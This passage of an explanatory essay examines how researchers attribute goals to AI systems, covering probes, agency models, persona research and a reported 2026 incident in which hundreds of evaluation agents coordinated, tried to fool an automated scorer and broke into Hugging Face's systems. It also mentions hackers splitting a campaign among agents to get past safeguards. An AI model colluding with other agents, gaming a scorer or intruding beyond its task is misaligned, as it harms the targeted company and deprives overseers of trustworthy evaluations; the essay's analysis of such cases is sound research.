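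*What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Ma and Rui, but the two studies may be counting different things. *What's the plan?* looks for a representation of the rhyme at the end of the first line, which includes the rhyme word as well as the line break.

A planned rhyme is a small goal that lasts for one line, so these results do not show whether a language model has goals that last for a whole conversation. The models studied are also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026, which may plan differently.

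Researchers can check their methods for finding longer-lasting goals by first training a known goal into a model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, and investigators recovered the objective. Such tests show that a method can find a goal that is present, but researchers would also want to know how often it reports a goal in a model that has none.

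### A classifier for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, wanted a way to detect goal-directedness without knowing the goal. They compare two ways in which a policy π could have arisen:

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | unrestricted rewards)

For the numerator, we pick a few states or moves at random, reward only those, and find a near-optimal policy. For the denominator, we do the same with random rewards everywhere. If both kinds of reward are equally likely beforehand, and a classifier gives a probability p that a given policy came from sparse rewards, the policy's score is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

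Xu and Rivera associate sparse rewards with goal-directedness because a system has to look far ahead to earn them. For example, a robot that earns a point only on reaching a door has to look further ahead than one that earns a point for every step towards it.

Xu and Rivera tried to extend this idea to the language model LLaMA-2-7B. They trained one copy on maths problems using its errors on every piece of text, and another using its errors on only one random piece per problem. A classifier learned to use the copies' internal activity to tell them apart. It also correctly ordered copies trained on a different set of problems by how many pieces per problem were used to measure errors in training, from one through ten to all of them. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary.

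The analogy with sparse rewards is weak. Training on a different random piece of text each time rewards the same predictions in the long run as training on every piece, but gives less feedback per problem. It doesn't require the model to look further ahead, so the classifier may detect how much feedback a model received rather than how goal-directed it is.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to the whole approach because it assumes that systems with the same goal have something in common inside. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks in which it sorted points into two groups. They trained linear and non-linear probes to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard concluded that networks do not directly encode goals.

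This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. We can usually tell which task a network has learned by giving it points from both tasks and seeing which it sorts correctly. Its answers depend only on its weights and the points, so the weights must contain the information in some form that the probes could not detect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the choice of probe could explain the failure, but they think it is significant that both kinds failed.

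Different weights can compute the same function, which is a difficulty for such probes. If a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, the weights 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6, or −3 and −2. A probe that compares separately trained networks has to treat all these pairs as equivalent.

A probe on one network's activity does not have this problem, because the trained Sokoban network's weights stay the same from level to level, so its pattern for "push this box left" can stay the same too. The experiment suggests that Xu and Rivera's classifier might fail on an unrelated model, and that a general-purpose probe on raw weights is not a promising way to look for goals. It does not directly refute their results, since all their language models were copies of LLaMA-2-7B and probably still used similar patterns.

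### Many mechanisms for one goal

Several mechanisms can serve the same goal (multiple realisability), even within a single network, as they seem to in the maze network. A probe that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence against a goal, because the goal may be present in another form. But multiple realisability does not show that goals are unreal, since researchers can test each system with its own alignment map.

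A system might also pursue a goal without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice with brain cells that track the animal's progress through a task. The language model in the grid world may do something similar, since a probe could decode its distance from the goal with an average error of about three steps. Researchers who look only for a representation of the goal could miss what guides such a system.

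Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly in the environment. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. If cheese is the only yellow thing it encounters, "it wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" predict the same behaviour. We would have to look at its surroundings to understand why searching for yellow things keeps it fed.

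Researchers do take their labels from the environment. Mini and colleagues called their channels "cheese-tracking" because of where the cheese was in the mazes, which they could not have learned from the activations alone. But internal evidence can still rule out some attributions. If nothing inside the mouse differs between a piece of cheese and a yellow brick, it cannot respond to the difference, and we can predict that it will run to the brick. "It wants something yellow" is then a better explanation than "It wants cheese", even though nobody could have distinguished between these explanations by watching the mouse in its usual surroundings.

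## Whose goal it is: parts, whole systems and groups

A system can seem to pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. Many reinforcement learning programs, for example, have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will earn. The actor learns to choose actions with a high predicted reward, and the critic learns to predict more accurately. Neither part maximises the real reward, but the program as a whole seems to.

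### The actor and the critic

Suppose a program of this kind recommends videos and earns a reward of 1 if the user then watches another. Hooked users do this 90% of the time, and other users 10%. A documentary hooks 30% of users and a cliffhanger 80%. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 for the documentary and 0.74 for the cliffhanger, so the actor shows the cliffhanger.

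In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to find the agents in such a system. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Their causal models therefore include the rule, or mechanism, that determines each variable's value. The mechanism for an agent's decision is its policy. Researchers change the other mechanisms, let the system learn about the change, and check which policies are different afterwards. A mouse, for example, will stop pressing a lever that no longer opens the door to some cheese, but a stone will fall the same way whatever effects its fall has.

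The method can also distinguish ends from means. If we move the cheese away from the door and the mouse no longer responds to changes in whether the lever opens the door, then opening the door was only a means.

The method identifies two agents in the video program, the actor and the critic. By a standard test, an agent has an incentive to influence something only if doing so could affect its utility. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, which depends on the video and the critic's predictions but not on whether the user gets hooked. The critic's utility depends on what the user does, but only the actor chooses the video. So neither agent seems to have an incentive to hook users, which is puzzling because hooking users is how the program gets its reward.

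Kenton and colleagues suggested that we could also model the program as a single agent that maximises the real reward, but they did not explain what would justify this. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) provide that explanation in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*.

### When several agents make one

Their argument extends causal abstraction, which requires two models to agree about the effects of interventions, to models with explicit mechanisms. In these models, an intervention changes a rule, such as how often each video hooks users. The high-level model of the video program includes the video, the user's state and the reward, but leaves out the critic. Its single agent chooses the video with the highest average real reward.

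Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree. For example, suppose the company instead starts to reward the program when users log off. Once the critic learns this, it predicts 0.66 for the documentary and 0.26 for the cliffhanger, so the actor switches to the documentary. A single agent that maximised the real reward would switch too. This solves the puzzle because the single agent's reward depends on the user's state, which gives it an incentive to influence that state.

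The result depends on which interventions we allow. No intervention on the high-level model corresponds to changing the critic alone. If someone froze the critic's predictions before the company changed the reward, the actor would keep showing the cliffhanger and earn 0.26 instead of 0.66. The program would no longer behave as though it wanted the reward.

The proof also assumes that the critic's predictions are accurate for both videos, but a critic can minimise its error by predicting accurately only for the video that the actor shows. Suppose the actor always shows the documentary, and the critic wrongly predicts 0.2 for the cliffhanger. Neither part can do better by changing on its own, so the program keeps earning 0.34 when it could earn 0.74. Programs usually avoid this by occasionally trying other actions. The goal of the whole program therefore depends on how its parts learn, as well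 as on what each one maximises.

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, usually best response, which means doing as well as possible given all the other mechanisms. Something is an agent if its policy meets the standard whatever the other mechanisms are. Because a constant utility function makes every policy rational, they call an agent non-trivial only if its policy also changes in response to some change in the other mechanisms. This condition rules out the stone, but the mouse could still be given a constant utility function because the condition concerns behaviour and not the goal.

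With this definition they can prove that some groups are not agents. Suppose that a high-level model is an abstraction of a low-level one, and that every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. A high-level variable cannot then be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- All the low-level parts that make it up follow fixed rules, which stay the same when other mechanisms change.
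- The high-level model keeps every distinction in the information that the variable responds to.

The second condition is necessary because a fixed rule can look flexible to someone who can't see what the rule depends on. Suppose a door opens only for people with badges, but a high-level model records only whether a person is standing there. In that model, the door seems to have a policy of letting people in on days when most visitors have badges and a policy of keeping them out on other days, even though its rule stays the same.

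Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help with debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot mistakes. Debate works only if the debaters have not in effect become a single agent with another aim. But it may be hard to say whether a language model meets the first condition, because its weights stay the same while it debates, yet it responds to everything its opponent writes. We could describe it as one fixed policy that takes in new text or as a policy that changes during the debate.

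Even agents with the same goal may not form a single agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each earns 1 point if they both choose 0, and 2 points if they both choose 1. Otherwise they earn nothing. If both choose 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both.

The result changes if each agent expects the other to adapt to its choice, since both then choose 1. Jørgensen and colleagues also note that other standards of rationality may matter for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves. An agent that expected its copy to make the same choice would also choose 1. Whether the two count as one agent therefore depends partly on how they reason about each other.

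### Five countries and their citizens

Most groups contain members with different goals. To study such a case, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country voted on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the pollution of all five, and a, b and d vary from person to person. The researchers then lowered some citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might. They asked whether they could predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ².

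This high-level model makes definite predictions. It assumes an equilibrium, in which no country can gain by changing only its own pollution, and each country then pollutes by

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Suppose there are just two countries, with A/B = 4 and D/B = ½ in each. Each produces 1 unit of pollution. If a campaign lowers A/B to 3 in the first country, its pollution falls to 0.625. The second country's pollution then rises to 1.125, because extra pollution does less harm when the total is lower.

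The simulation compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 simulated interventions to predict how changes in the citizens affect the countries, then tested it on 500 more. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay as it was before the intervention.

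| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

These figures reflect errors in the neural network's translation as well as collective agency. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method, each country is exactly equivalent to a single agent, because the sum of its citizens' utilities is a function of the same form. The remaining error must therefore come from the network.

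The random dictator's result is also easy to misread. In any one vote, the country behaves like an agent with a goal, because whoever is picked acts rationally on her own preferences. But the goal changes with each draw, and a model that gives the country one lasting utility function cannot track it. Some of the model's error also comes from chance, since nobody could know in advance who would be picked.

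Jørgensen and colleagues offer the simulation as a proof of concept and say they preferred simplicity to realism. They assume that all citizens vote rationally and that the votes end in an equilibrium. They also assume that interventions change a country's A/B but not its D/B, though this is certain only for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves method. The population never changes, and the test interventions come from the same distribution as the training ones. The baseline, which predicts no change at all, is also weak.

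Majority voting also produces a goal more easily when the vote is on a single quantity. Each citizen here has a favourite level of pollution and likes other levels less the further they are from it. With three separate options, majority voting may not produce a goal at all. Suppose one citizen ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function could represent these majorities, because it would have to give A a higher number than itself.

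### The network, the character and the software

When a language model seems to pursue a goal, the goal may belong to the network, to a character the network plays, or to the software around it. Suppose a program sends a model some failing tests, runs the code the model writes, and repeats this until every test passes. If engineers can swap in a different network and the program still works towards passing the tests, that goal belongs mainly to the software and its instructions. If the model flatters its users whatever instructions the software sends, the flattery more likely comes from the network.

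The idea of a character became influential through *Role play with large language models* by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). They argued that a model trained to continue text can play many characters, and that early in a conversation it has not settled on one. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot that says it has thought of an object may name a different one if we regenerate its final answer, and the new object will still fit all its earlier replies. They therefore attributed beliefs and goals to the characters and not to the network. They added that this distinction offers little protection, since a model that plays a character bent on survival, and that can send emails or move money, could do as much harm as a real person in that position.

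Chatbots have since become more consistent, because companies train them to play one character, the assistant. In 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for this character inside the network. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found directions in a network's activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or malice. Adding activity along one of these directions strengthened the trait. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied models that had learned to give bad advice on one subject and then behaved badly on many others. It traced much of this behaviour to a feature that resembled a toxic character. The training seems to have changed which character the model played, rather than adding many separate bad goals.

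*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared 275 characters in three open models and found that they differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Some long conversations, such as those with distressed users, gradually moved the models away from the assistant. The assistant's goal may therefore fail to predict what the same network does later in the conversation.

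Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that we can understand much of a chatbot's behaviour by asking what the assistant character would do. They leave open whether the network also has goals of its own. It might be like an actor who plays the assistant for private reasons, or at the other extreme, more like a stage, with no goals of its own. We could look for evidence of the network's own goals by checking which goals stay the same when the character changes. If a network tried to prolong conversations while playing an assistant, a pirate and a villain, it would be unlikely that all three characters shared that aim by coincidence.

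The network may have parts with different goals. In a comment on the 2022 post *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, a reader pointed out that we can describe a three-layer network as one agent or as three agents that pass messages to each other. Training proceeds in the same way under either description. But suppose each layer specialises in a different task, and training adjusts it only for that task. The three layers could then learn different values, and the network's behaviour would be a compromise between them. The reader accepts that specialisation in real networks is much less strict. Counting the agents inside most networks is therefore probably misleading.

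Sometimes none of the AI systems involved has the goal. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that divided a cyber campaign among several AI agents to get around safeguards. The hackers had the goal, and each agent may have had only its own small task. Anderson concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

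### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to be taking a test of its hacking skills alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for the research group Redwood Research.

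Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They also believed that an automated scorer would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack grew out of a joint effort to fool this scorer, and that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how it worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, and the agents had a way to pass within hours of starting to communicate. The goal of passing explains the attack only if we also attribute to the agents the false belief that the scorer would check their methods.

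The evidence consists of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. This was far too much for the three investigators to read in their six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. About 95% of the agents in the incident were copies of another model, which OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, readers criticised these restrictions and OpenAI's right to redact the report.

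The conclusion about motive therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did, without any interventions. An agent's written reasoning describes the agent itself and could be wrong, but here the agents' actions mostly agree with what they wrote. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for solutions. Before the attack, most of the group's work went into finding ways to fool the scorer.

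### One goal or hundreds

The case for a collective goal starts with how the agents organised themselves. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. As it became less active, other coordinators took on more. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. The description "the group is trying to fool the scorer" predicts much of this behaviour, and continues to do so as individual agents come and go.

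But the agents' separate goals could also explain much of it. Each agent's goal was to pass its own test, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Similarly, people trapped in the same building may search for an exit together without becoming a collective agent.

It is harder to explain why some agents risked their own results if each agent had a separate goal. Suppose an agent can run an experiment that lowers its own chance of passing by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of every agent in a group of 500, including itself, by 1 point. The group gains 490 points in total, but the agent loses 9. An agent that cared only about its own score would refuse to run the experiment. Wijk and colleagues found a number of agents that took such risks, and some wrecked their own runs.

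The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Recruiting agents sought out others with little budget left, and told some that they had already spoiled their chances and so had nothing to lose. Since such agents also had nothing to gain, we still need to explain why they helped. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". A researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, though the investigators could not look into this.

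Rosas draws on evolutionary biology and economics to explain why agents sacrificed themselves without a clear reason. Biologists explain some sacrifices by kin selection: a gene for helping relatives can spread because the relatives often carry it too. For copies of one model, the way training assigns rewards may be a closer comparison. Suppose ten copies work together, and one gives up 1 point so that the other nine can gain half a point each. If training gives every copy the group's average reward, the sacrifice raises each copy's reward by 0.35 points. If training scores each copy separately, the copy that made the sacrifice loses 1 point. A commenter on *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* doubts that companies usually train models on shared rewards. If the commenter is right, the sacrifices would need another explanation, such as a general habit of being helpful.

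The simplest explanation at present is probably that many agents had similar goals and beliefs and were willing to help one another. This predicts both the cooperation and its failures, since the agents sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict. Attributing a single goal to the whole group usefully summarises where most of the effort went, but nobody has shown that it predicts more. To test this by the standard of Jørgensen and colleagues, researchers could safely repeat the situation with different scoring rules and compare how well one collective utility function and many individual ones predict the new division of work. If agents with no chance of passing moved to whatever project now helped the group most, that would favour the collective goal.

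Public discussion of the incident has been more polarised. According to *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* (2026), some people describe an early machine civilisation, while others see an ordinary security failure, with exposed credentials and poorly isolated software. An article from VUB, a university in Brussels, criticises the talk of AI civilisations as anthropomorphic. The two accounts mostly answer different questions. The security failures explain how the agents could get into Hugging Face's systems, and the agents' goals and beliefs help to explain why they tried, but neither explanation requires a civilisation.

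### Agents made of agents

Companies, social movements and countries often behave like agents, and so do the people in them. The Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in Prague calls this hierarchical agency. In its 2022 announcement, the group points out that game theory describes relations between agents at the same level, such as two rival companies, but that we have no equally good theory of the "vertical" relations between a composite agent and its parts.

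Social choice theory explains how a group's preference can arise from its members' preferences, but not how the group changes its members in return. The announcement gives the example of a movement that turns its followers into cultists, who become less like agents as the movement becomes more like one. A team and the company it belongs to may also compete for the loyalty of the same employees.

The recruiters in the Hugging Face incident resemble the cult in some ways. They urged agents to give up their own tasks for the group, so the group's effort both depended on its members' goals and affected them. Jørgensen and colleagues can tell us when to treat a group as one agent, but their models describe equilibria, not how an equilibrium forms. An observer who arrived after the recruiters had succeeded might find agents that all wanted the same thing, and would not see that some had wanted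 something else a day earlier.
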